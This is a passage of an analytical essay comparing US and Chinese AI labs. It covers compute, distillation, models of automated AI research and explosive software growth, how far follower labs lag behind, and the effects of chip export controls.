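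The gap is smaller for China's largest companies. According to Kyle Chan's written testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. The gap is also smaller for the countries as a whole. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the US share of the AI compute installed since 2022 at 72% and China's at about 10%. Smuggled chips probably made up about a third of China's total through 2025, though that estimate could be off by a factor of two either way.

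China's own chips fall far short of closing the compute gap. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images to estimate the computing power of Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China. They counted the cooling units on the roofs, worked out how much power the buildings could use, and then used Huawei's sales figures to estimate which chips were inside. Their estimate was the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The world's largest data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much. Horinger probably serves many companies, so no single lab is likely to have all of it.

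### Research or customers

At a conference at Tsinghua University in January 2026, Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said American labs had 10 to 100 times as much compute as Chinese labs. He said meeting daily demand took up most of Chinese labs' compute and left them "stretched to the limit," while OpenAI and others put huge resources into next-generation research. eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) reported his remarks, drawing on the South China Morning Post.

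If Lin is right, a comparison of total compute understates the follower's disadvantage in research. Suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute and uses 80% of it to serve customers, while the leader uses 40%. If both use the rest for research, the follower has a thirtieth of the leader's research compute.

Not every lab has the problem Lin describes. Z.ai used almost none of its compute to serve customers, and MiniMax about a fifth, so they have little compute for research because they have little compute overall. Popular services take chips away from research, but they also earn money to buy more. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so they have less to reinvest.

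DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei processors in Inner Mongolia to answer users' requests, and has no current plans to train models on them, according to TechNode (2026), which cites Bloomberg. This could leave more of its other chips free for research. If DeepSeek's models became good enough to do research, the Huawei chips could also run AI researchers. But chips used only for inference add labor but no experiments, so these AI researchers would help DeepSeek little if labor and experiments are strong complements.

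DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, apparently told investors in May 2026 that compute is the one thing keeping China's top labs from catching up. The remark comes from a purported transcript of the meeting that leaked in July, according to Trivium China's *Leaked DeepSeek transcript lays bare China's compute bottleneck* (2026). Liang was raising money at the time, much of which would presumably go to chips, but Lin had made the same complaint without an obvious financial motive.

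### Experiments or final runs

A company that trails the leader should need fewer experiments, because it can learn from the leader which ideas work. Denain and Wu therefore expected followers to spend a larger share of their R&D compute on final training runs. MiniMax spent 22.6%, more than twice OpenAI's 9.6%, but Z.ai spent only 12.3%.

Even MiniMax's figure may have little to do with catching up, because its final runs included Hailuo, a family of video models. Without Hailuo, the share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. That estimate is too low, because the total still includes the research behind Hailuo. With only three companies and such wide intervals, Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive.

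The figures show that borrowed knowledge has not made experiments unnecessary. Both Chinese companies still spent more than three-quarters of their R&D compute on something other than the final training runs of released models. Some of this went to synthetic data and unreleased models, so the share for experiments alone is unknown.

How much a lab spends on chips relative to everything else gives a rough hint about σ. In Whitfill and Wu's method, a cost-minimizing lab keeps this ratio proportional to the relative price of staff, raised to the power σ−1. According to Epoch AI, junior researchers earn $100,000 to $200,000 a year at DeepSeek and about $350,000 at OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* tentatively estimates that compute costs Chinese companies about 60% more than it would without sanctions. Together, these differences make staff about a quarter as expensive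 relative to compute as in the United States. If σ is 2.58, Chinese labs should spend an eighth as much on compute per dollar of pay as American labs do; if it is 0.71, they should spend about 1.5 times as much.

If everything in the table's third row counts as staff, MiniMax spends 0.7 times as much on R&D compute per dollar of pay as Anthropic, and Z.ai 1.1 times as much. Those ratios fit σ of about 1.3 and 0.95, respectively. The calculation is crude because it covers only three companies and the third row includes marketing and much else. A follower that borrows the leader's results also needs less compute, which pushes the estimates of σ up. Still, they look much closer to Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1) than to the 2.58 that Whitfill and Wu found for raw compute.

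### The capability lag

Every model at the frontier of the Epoch Capabilities Index since 2023 has come from the United States, according to Epoch AI. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

In December 2025, for example, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 on the index. OpenAI's o4-mini had scored 144.9 in April of that year, so DeepSeek was nearly eight months behind. Each score is uncertain by several points, so it is hard to measure the lag to within a few months.

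In October 2026, DeepSeek researchers estimated in internal discussions that the best Chinese models were about three to six months behind the best American ones. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reported the estimate, which Parekh (2026) relays in the newsletter post *AI*. The AI Futures Project gives the same range and estimates that the United States has about five times as much compute as China. If anything, the lag is now slightly shorter than its average since 2023.

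These comparisons cover only models that the public can use. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, said at the Tsinghua conference that the gap may be widening, because American companies have many models they haven't released. OpenAI and Anthropic use their strongest models internally before anyone outside can test them, so the lag between the labs' best models may be longer than the four months between their released ones.

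The size of the final training run is a poor guide to how far a lab lags behind. According to Epoch AI's data, training took 4 × 10^24 operations for DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, and 3.5 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 3, released a month later. Grok 3 used almost 90 times as much compute and scored slightly lower. Epoch AI considers Grok 3 inefficient for its size, so this is an extreme case. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking may be more typical. It used about a sixteenth of the compute estimated for OpenAI's GPT-5, came out three months later and scored five points lower.

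### Can a lab with few chips out-invent a richer one?

In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI considers how a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute might keep up. Any method has to help the smaller lab more than the leader, since one that makes both twice as efficient leaves the tenfold gap unchanged.

A lab with less compute might keep up by inventing better algorithms. DeepSeek developed multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs while it runs, and GRPO, a way to train models by trial and error that uses less compute. A lab with few chips has a strong reason to look for such savings. It can also take more risks, because a failed training run costs it much less than it would cost OpenAI.

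Epoch AI doubts this is enough. Richer labs can test more ideas at scale and attract many of the best researchers. OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior staff about twice what DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for China's lower cost of living. OpenAI and Google produced modern language models based on the transformer, the scaling laws that predict how models improve with size, and reasoning models.

The last point shows less about compute than it seems to, because those companies had more researchers as well as more chips. Epoch AI concedes that the inventors may not have needed much compute, which fits Greenblatt's observation that researchers first found several of the largest advances in small runs. A better argument comes from Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, who used to work at OpenAI. He told the Tsinghua conference that Chinese researchers are expert at getting the most out of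 few chips but are unwilling to take risks to define the next paradigm. His view contradicts the idea that scarce compute encourages researchers to take risks.

### Copying what works

A follower can skip most of the work of finding an idea if it learns that the idea works, sometimes even without knowing the details. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, was a major advance that DeepMind at first described only in outline. Within seven months, a small academic team had built a system that scored 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90%, using about half the compute. Several labs also released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, o1. DeepSeek-R1 took perhaps a tenth of o1's training compute, although Epoch AI calls its figure for o1 a speculative guess.

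Epoch AI gives several reasons why copying probably can't cover a tenfold gap. A follower needs time to work out a rival's method and then has to train a new model, which might take three months while the leader moves on. Economists have also measured how much companies gain from each other's research. In one study, a firm's market value rose by 2–3% when companies working on similar technology raised their R&D by 10%. If that relationship held for a tenfold increase in others' R&D, the firm's market value would rise to 1.6 to 2 times its original level, far less than tenfold. Epoch AI acknowledges that market value is not research output.

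It also argues that leading labs copy smaller ones too, by reading their papers and studying their open models. This seems the weakest of its reasons. A lab that is half a year ahead already knows much of what its follower has discovered, so it gains less from copying than the follower does. Secrecy does favor the leader, because Chinese labs publish many of their methods while OpenAI and Anthropic mostly don't.

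### Training on a rival's outputs

In distillation, a lab that is behind trains its model on a stronger model's answers, which are more concrete than an idea. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude, and counted over 13 million exchanges from MiniMax alone. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have collected around 100 billion tokens this way. DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion to distill R1 into smaller models.

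DeepSeek distilled R1 into Alibaba's Qwen2.5 by training four sizes of the model on R1's answers. The table gives the resulting models' scores on competition mathematics (AIME and MATH) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
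| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Even the smallest distilled model keeps most of R1's score on MATH, but it loses more than half on the other two tests. Epoch AI estimates that distillation cut the pretraining compute needed by a factor of several on GPQA and by a factor of hundreds or more on MATH, so a single test can make distillation look far more powerful than it is.

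Broader comparisons suggest a smaller gain from distillation. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size while using a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI's small models probably have several times fewer parameters than the large models they were distilled from, and people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only 56% of the time. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can save several times the compute across a wide range of abilities. A saving of three to five times would shrink a tenfold compute gap to two- or threefold.

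Distillation has several limits. Developers may tune distilled models to particular tests, and the owner of the stronger model can refuse service. A lab also still has to train its model by trial and error on its own chips to get good reasoning on many kinds of task. Most importantly for a follower, distillation only makes it easier to reach a level that another lab has already reached, so it doesn't help a lab surpass the model it copies.

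Epoch AI concludes that labs with a tenth of the leader's compute probably can't fully make up for the shortfall, though a large breakthrough could change that. This looks right, because distillation is the only one of the three methods that clearly helps the follower more than the leader, and the owner of the model being distilled can block it.

### Why a steady lag doesn't reveal σ

A follower whose lag stays the same length is progressing as fast as the leader. The formula predicts that a lab working alone, with a tenth of the leader's experiments and the same human staff, would progress at only 0.24 to 0.46 times the leader's speed, depending on σ. The Chinese labs have plenty of good researchers, but they have not been working alone, so a constant lag doesn't show that researchers substitute very easily for experiments.

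Labs with less compute have used other labs' results to avoid running some experiments themselves. They have also rented AI models to do work that would otherwise take more staff, since a programmer in Hangzhou who gets access to Claude has much the same help as one in San Francisco.

The next table shows how much this matters. It assumes the leader's AI does as much work as its human staff, the follower has as many people as the leader, and α = 0.5. The last row also assumes that what the follower learns from the leader is worth 40% of the leader's experiments.

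| Follower's relative speed | σ = 0.71 | σ = 1 | σ = 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With only its own chips | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| Also renting as much AI as the leader uses | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| Also borrowing results | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.79 |

Once the follower borrows results, its speed is nearly the same for every σ. A relative speed of 0.7 is consistent with σ = 0.71 and borrowed results worth 45% of the leader's experiments, or with σ = 2.58 and borrowed results worth 23%. Nobody can measure the value of borrowed results well enough to tell which is right.

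The lag could also stay steady without any borrowing. In METR's equation, a lab that is behind gets more progress from the same effort. If both labs' efforts grow at the same rate, the follower falls back until this advantage offsets its smaller effort, and then the two labs move at the same speed. At tenfold software progress a year, the follower would settle between seven and eight months behind, either with σ = 0.71 and β = 1 or with σ = 2.58 and β = 0.53.

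That is close to the average lag on Epoch AI's index, but partly by luck. The calculation covers only software, and Chinese models are also trained with much less compute, which should put them further behind. Their developers probably make up some of the difference by borrowing from other labs.

### What happens if the borrowing stops

American companies and the US government are now trying to restrict both distillation and Chinese access to chips abroad. Since September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic have policed distillation more aggressively. Chinese researchers say the companies' newest models give weaker answers to accounts that look suspicious. According to Parekh, a US rule that took effect on November 19 requires data centers in Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, to get a license before providing advanced chips to Chinese customers. Rhodium Group's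 *Recursive Self-Denial* estimates that strict enforcement of such controls would widen the compute gap between the US and China from six times to 12 times in 2027.

The DeepSeek researchers who put the lag at three to six months thought it could grow to nine if distillation, or training on American models' outputs, became impossible. By their estimate, then, distillation shortens the lag by three to six months.

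Moonshot depends more on rented chips. The vast majority of its Nvidia chips were in data centers outside China, according to Parekh's summary of The Information's reporting. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that the company expects its usual six months between major releases to stretch to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas compute. If Moonshot would work half as fast with a fifth of its compute, the exponent on compute is 0.43. If it would do so with a tenth, the exponent is 0.30. The AI 2027 forecasters guessed 0.40 for a similar cut. The agreement is encouraging, but the comparison is rough because a lab with fewer chips also takes longer over the final training run, and a delay well beyond 12 months would mean a much larger exponent.

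Neither figure has been observed yet. The Chinese labs are losing access to chips and to a rival's outputs within a few months of each other, so if their next models lag further behind in 2027, that would not show which loss caused it.

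## Does the leader's advantage grow once AI does the research?

Chinese labs have stayed within months of the leaders while people still did much of the research. Some in the industry expect that to change. Whitfill and Wu quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who thinks a temporary lead could be "parlayed into a durable advantage" once AI systems help to build better ones. Comparing two labs at a single moment can't test this idea, because it leaves out the feedback loop in which better software lets a lab run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers improve the software further.

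### An equation for software progress

Whitfill and Wu write the feedback as

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

A is the quality of a lab's software, and dA/dt is how fast it improves. F is the CES function of experiment compute and labor, λ is the parallelization penalty, and θ is a constant that sets the units. The exponent φ equals 1 − β in METR's equation. Ideas therefore get harder to find as software improves if φ is below 1, and easier if φ is above 1.

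Once AI does all the research, labor is L = (A × K_inf)/c, so A affects progress in two ways. It changes how hard the next idea is to find, through A^φ, and how many AI researchers the lab can run, through L.

### When does growth become explosive?

Growth is explosive when each doubling of A takes less time than the one before, indefinitely. Whitfill and Wu work out when this happens with a fixed stock of chips, and the answer depends on σ. As before, α is the weight on compute.

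| σ | Condition for explosive growth | Left side if λ = 0.5, φ = 0.7, α = 0.5 | Time for each doubling, relative to the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1 | φ > 1 | 0.7 | 1.23 |
| 1 | φ + (1−α)λ > 1 | 0.95 | 1.04 |
| above 1 | φ + λ > 1 | 1.2 | 0.87 |

The values of λ and φ are illustrative, but they fit the estimates that Chan and colleagues cite. Those estimates mainly constrain the ratio λ/(1−φ), to between 1.2 and 1.9. The values used here give a ratio of 1.7.

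When σ is below 1, F levels off as it nears the ceiling set by experiment compute. Progress can then accelerate only through A^φ, which requires φ above 1. Whitfill and Wu find a φ above 1 fairly implausible, because human researchers could then set off an intelligence explosion without AI.

When σ is 1, F equals K^α × L^(1−α). K is fixed and L grows in proportion to A, so the research term adds (1−α)λ to the exponent on A. The weight on compute, α, makes this feedback weaker but doesn't eliminate it.

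When σ is above 1, labor can substitute for experiments. Once AI researchers are plentiful, they supply nearly all the effort, F grows in proportion to A, and the full λ is added to φ. Whether φ + λ exceeds 1 is an open question, and Whitfill and Wu describe the evidence as mixed.

Taken literally, explosive growth reaches infinity in a finite time. If the first doubling takes three months and each later one takes 0.87 times as long as the last, infinitely many doublings fit into 23 months. Software must reach physical limits before then. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) guesses that AI software could become between a million and 10^16 times as efficient after AI takes over the research, and calls this a massive uncertainty.

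### The follower runs on a slower clock

Whitfill and Wu don't compare two labs, but their equation gives a simple answer when it is applied to a leader and a follower. Suppose both have automated their research completely, and the follower has a fraction q of the leader's experiment compute and the same fraction of its inference compute. When its software is as good as the leader's was at some earlier date, it can run q times as many experiments and q times as many AI researchers as the leader could then. Constant returns to scale then make its research effort q times the leader's, as in the earlier tenfold example, and its rate of progress is

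θ × A^φ × [q × F(K, L)]^λ = q^λ × (the leader's rate at the same A)

This is true at every level of A. The follower therefore goes through the same stages as the leader at q^λ of the speed, and its software after t months matches the leader's after q^λ × t months. As before, this result doesn't depend on σ or α, and it doesn't depend on φ either.

If the follower has a tenth of the leader's compute and there is no parallelization penalty (λ = 1), research progress that takes the leader six months takes the follower 60. With λ = 0.5, it takes the follower about 19 months. If that penalty applies only to the number of AI researchers, as in Ryan Greenblatt's estimate, a Cobb-Douglas production function gives 34 months.

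Forethought thinks there is about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion compresses more than three years of AI progress into less than one, with no added compute. Its model fixes σ at 1. Under the rule with λ = 0.5, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would take a little over three years to make the progress the leader makes in one. If the leader made three years of progress in one year, the follower would therefore advance at roughly today's pace.

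### What σ decides

The follower's delay in months is the same for every σ, but the leader can make much more progress in that time for some values of σ than for others. The table below uses the earlier example, in which the leader's AI researchers do 1,000 times the work of its staff and the follower has a tenth of the compute, and adds a penalty of λ = 0.5. It gives progress in years at the leader's old pace, with human researchers only.

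| σ | Leader's pace with AI researchers | Lead gained per year, human staff | Lead gained per year, AI researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 0.71 | 2.2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 5.6 | 0.4 | 3.8 |
| 2.58 | 18 | 0.3 | 12 |

With human staff, the leader's advantage grows fastest when labor and experiments are perfect complements. Automation reverses the order, so the advantage grows faster the more easily labor can substitute for experiments. With perfect complements, it grows no faster than it did with human staff. It grows three times as fast when the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.71, and about 40 times as fast when σ is 2.58.

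The table assumes that each lab's pace stays constant for the year. This overstates the lead when σ is below 1, because progress slows as ideas get harder to find, and understates it when growth is explosive. Suppose the leader's software efficiency first doubles in three months and each later doubling is faster. After a year, the leader's software is 38 times as efficient as at the start. The follower, at λ = 0.5, has reached the level the leader had after 3.8 months, which is 2.4 times the starting efficiency. If the leader's doublings had stayed at three months, its software would be 16 times as efficient after a year, and the follower's would still be 2.4 times.

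A limit on how good software can get eventually closes this gap. If the leader reaches the limit after six months, the follower reaches it after 19 months and has equally good software from then on. The follower would still have only a tenth of the chips to train and run its models on, and the leader would have had more than a year in which nobody else had comparable AI.

### What happens without the simplifying assumptions

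The slower-clock result requires fixed compute, no copying, no human contribution, and two labs that start at the same level. None of these conditions fully holds.

**Compute keeps growing.** In a July 2026 note for METR, Kwa puts the growth of compute at threefold a year. At that rate, compute takes about 25 months to grow tenfold, so if both labs keep pace with it, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute has what the leader had 25 months earlier. If software growth isn't explosive, the follower's software therefore settles into a lag of about 25 months, whatever the values of σ and λ. That is much longer than the seven months by which Chinese models have trailed on average, but those labs have had human researchers and have borrowed heavily. If software growth is explosive, the lag never settles, because the leader reaches the limits of software first.

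If the follower could reproduce every improvement eight months after the leader made it, its lag could never exceed eight months, however little compute it had. But the leader would make much more progress in eight months than it does today. At the rates in the table, eight months would be worth 1.5 years of progress at today's pace if σ = 0.71, nearly four years if σ = 1, and 12 years if σ = 2.58. Copying would also have to get faster to be as useful as it is now.

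Human staff matter to the follower for longer than to the leader, which keeps the follower above q^λ of the leader's speed, but this benefit disappears as software improves. In Whitfill and Wu's labor equation, the human staff, H, stays fixed while the AI term grows with A. Suppose each lab has the same number of people, and the leader's AI initially does as much work as its staff. By the time the leader's software is ten times better, people supply 9% of its labor. When the follower's software reaches the same level, people still supply half of its labor.

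A lab with less compute probably automates its research later than the leader. With a tenth of the training compute, it needs software ten times as efficient to build an equally capable AI researcher. Suppose it automates its research eight months after the leader. Matching the progress the leader made in those eight months would take it 3.2 times as long at λ = 0.5, or 25 months, and ten times as long at λ = 1, or 80 months. The leader would keep advancing during that time.

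**Experiments get cheaper.** In Whitfill and Wu's equation, better software multiplies AI researchers but never experiments. If software that is twice as efficient also let a lab run twice as many useful experiments on the same chips, both inputs would grow with A, and constant returns would give

dA/dt = θ × A^(φ+λ) × F(K, K_inf/c)^λ

The condition for explosive growth would then be φ + λ > 1 for every σ, including perfect complements. The elasticity would still affect the leader's initial speed, but it could no longer prevent the acceleration. The follower would still progress at q^λ times the leader's speed.

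Whitfill and Wu's near-frontier version rules this out unless a lab holds its target capability fixed for a while. The slower-clock result also does not hold in that version if each lab measures experiments against its own models, because the follower is then short only of labor, and σ matters again.

Of these changes, copying does the most for a follower. An early start and explosive growth do the most for the leader.

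### Are the leaders already speeding up?

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In a July note, Kwa estimates how much more research that represents. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and coding and other work combine according to a Cobb-Douglas function, each researcher's output is multiplied by 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

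The answer hardly changes if coding and other work are complements or substitutes. If they are strong complements, researchers would have moved most of their time away from coding, so AI must have made each hour of coding enormously more productive to raise output eightfold. If they are close substitutes, people would have moved into coding, and a smaller gain per hour explains the same output. The estimate is between 2.75 and 2.9 for elasticities from 0.5 to 2. (This elasticity is between two kinds of labor, and says nothing about how labor substitutes for experiments.)

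The estimate's weak point is its assumption that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In a METR trial in early 2025, ten developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code for a task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code now takes 1.8 times as many lines to do the same work, and AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the estimate falls to about 2. Kwa's own best guess is about 2.5, and he notes that some of his colleagues disagree with the analysis.

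Research also needs compute, so a lab speeds up by less than its researchers' productivity rises. With Greenblatt's exponents, 0.55 on labor and 0.45 on compute, making researchers 2.83 times as productive makes the lab 1.77 times as fast. By the same formula, the yearly tripling of compute speeds it up by a further factor of 1.6. So even at the company where AI has probably helped most, one year's growth in compute speeds up research nearly as much as all the coding agents so far.

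METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence available, although Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and looked at internal data on benchmarks, compute and headcount. They found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Different choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure was 1.4 when every developer's models were included.

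According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR also saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration. This is weak evidence against a low σ, because at σ = 0.71 a lab whose labor has doubled or tripled is still well below its ceiling and wouldn't notice much of a bottleneck yet.

Much of Anthropic's speedup might have come from catching up with a method that a rival had already found, with AI researchers playing a smaller part. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, points out that OpenAI's scores also began rising faster in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, while Anthropic's did not speed up then. Each company has sped up about twofold once, at different times. Anthropic may have taken the same step, large-scale training of models to reason by trial and error, a year later. Epoch AI's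 *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also dates the acceleration on most of its measures to the arrival of reasoning models, and finds none on WeirdML, a test in which models get only five attempts and no outside tools.

OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, published in November 2026, instead measures how well models that have had only pretraining predict unseen text, in this case OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and a colleague, 2026) fits two straight lines to the scores of the 13 models. The score improved by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

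Some of this may be a delayed payoff. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum commenter gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that the model released around the time of the break combined two years of accumulated research with compute the company hadn't been able to use. Ordinary human research could then explain the jump. gw calls this the hypothesis to beat, which seems fair. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the same chart as showing almost no progress in pretraining from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, nearly three years later, which fits gw's account. He also reports Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI admits that the test set is small.

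Loss also misses a large part of what makes a model capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 respectively on capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that follows pretraining. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) makes the same point while publishing Anthropic's loss curve. OpenAI's losses show a break that the broad capability indexes don't. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation for this mismatch, that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

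The leaders are probably improving their models somewhat faster than in 2024, and AI probably accounts for part of the speedup. The evidence doesn't yet show explosive growth, which would require AI to keep increasing that speedup. It also doesn't show much about whether followers are losing ground. A follower that pays for the same coding agents gets much of the same benefit, apart from whatever the leader's unreleased models add. According to Lorica, OpenAI's chief scientist thinks a burst of new training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing. If that happens inside one or two companies, the followers' lag will be a much better test of whether the leaders' advantage is growing than any benchmark trend at the leaders.

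Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." If labs publish less as their research speeds up, followers will have less to copy, and copying has helped them most so far.

### What this means for chip controls

The United States restricts exports to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. In the model, chip controls lower q, and the follower slows to q^λ of the leader's speed. Rhodium Group projects that strict enforcement would widen the US advantage from six times to 12. In the model, that would slow a fully automated Chinese developer's research by a factor of 1.4 at λ = 0.5 and 2 at λ = 1. The proportional loss does not depend on σ.

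*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) reports on a workshop that CSET held in July 2025, where participants disagreed about whether automated research would accelerate or level off. The report nevertheless concludes that compute advantages between companies and between countries would matter more if research were highly automated, because the organizations with the most compute could run more copies of an automated research operation, or run it faster. Compute controls could then let the United States and its allies slow a rival's automated research.

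They also argue that even if AI came to need far less compute, an organization with more chips could run more copies of it. The slower-clock result supports this, because greater efficiency raises A for both labs and leaves q unchanged. The step from more copies to more progress is weaker. If λ is low because the copies get in each other's way, a tenfold advantage in chips gives much less than a tenfold advantage in speed.

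*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that the United States has about ten times as much AI compute as China and a lead of about eight months in capability. America and its allies produce 50 to 100 times as much AI compute as China does, but China narrows the gap by buying chips with approval, smuggling them, having foreign factories make them for Chinese front companies, and renting them in foreign data centers. The White House has said that Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on rented Nvidia chips in Thailand. Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend closing all four routes and restricting China's access to the deep-ultraviolet machines it needs to make its own chips.

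Fist and colleagues think tighter chip controls could raise the compute advantage above 100 times, but they expect this to add only several months to the American lead. By an industry estimate, stopping Chinese companies from training on American models' outputs could add about seven more months. In the best case, the lead might exceed two years. The estimate for chips is consistent with the present lead. If a tenfold compute advantage goes with a lead of eight months, and each further factor of ten adds another eight, a hundredfold advantage gives 16 months.

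That extrapolation is based on a period in which Chinese labs could make up for scarce chips with good researchers and borrowed results. If AI did all the research, nobody could copy, and compute tripled every year, a tenfold compute advantage would mean a lag of 25 months and a hundredfold advantage a lag of 50. While followers can copy within eight months, cutting their compute further does little to lengthen the lag, but once they can't copy, the compute gap determines how long it is. Controls on chips and controls on copying therefore work better together than either does alone.

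A follower could cancel much of this advantage by stealing the leader's model. Fist and colleagues warn that AI companies can't currently stop well-resourced state hackers from stealing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A follower that stole an automated researcher would start level with the leader, at least for a while, but it would still run fewer copies and so make slower progress.

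Chip controls arguably matter less if labor and experiments are strong complements. Automated research would then speed up the leader only a little, and a lead of some months would stay about that long. The United States would gain less time to prepare for dangerous capabilities, which would make the drawbacks of the controls, such as lost sales and a stronger incentive for China to build its own chip industry, harder to justify.

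If research labor and experiments are complements, the leader gains less from automation, but chips become the one thing a follower can't do without. At σ = 0.71, renting a leader's AI does little for a follower that lacks experiments, so a chip control is hard to get around. If labor substitutes easily for experiments, the leader can gain a much bigger advantage, but a follower can get around the control by buying research labor through an ordinary subscription. A government therefore has more reason to care about who can use the best models if it expects σ to be high, and about chips and foreign data centers if it expects σ to be low.

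In either case, the effect of chip controls depends on when they start. If the leader's decisive period lasts six months, the chips each lab already has are what matter, and a ban on chipmaking machines affects only later chip production. Controls that start after AI has automated research would come too late to affect a fast takeoff.

Fist and colleagues want the longer lead mainly because it would give leading companies time to move compute from automated research to safety and security work, or to serving customers, without falling behind. In the model, the leader could do this and stay ahead. If a leader with ten times the follower's compute moved half of its research chips to safety, then at λ = 0.5 it would go at 0.71 of its former speed, and the follower's speed would rise from 0.32 to 0.45 of the leader's. With no parallelization penalty, the leader's speed would halve and the follower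 would still go only a fifth as fast as the leader.
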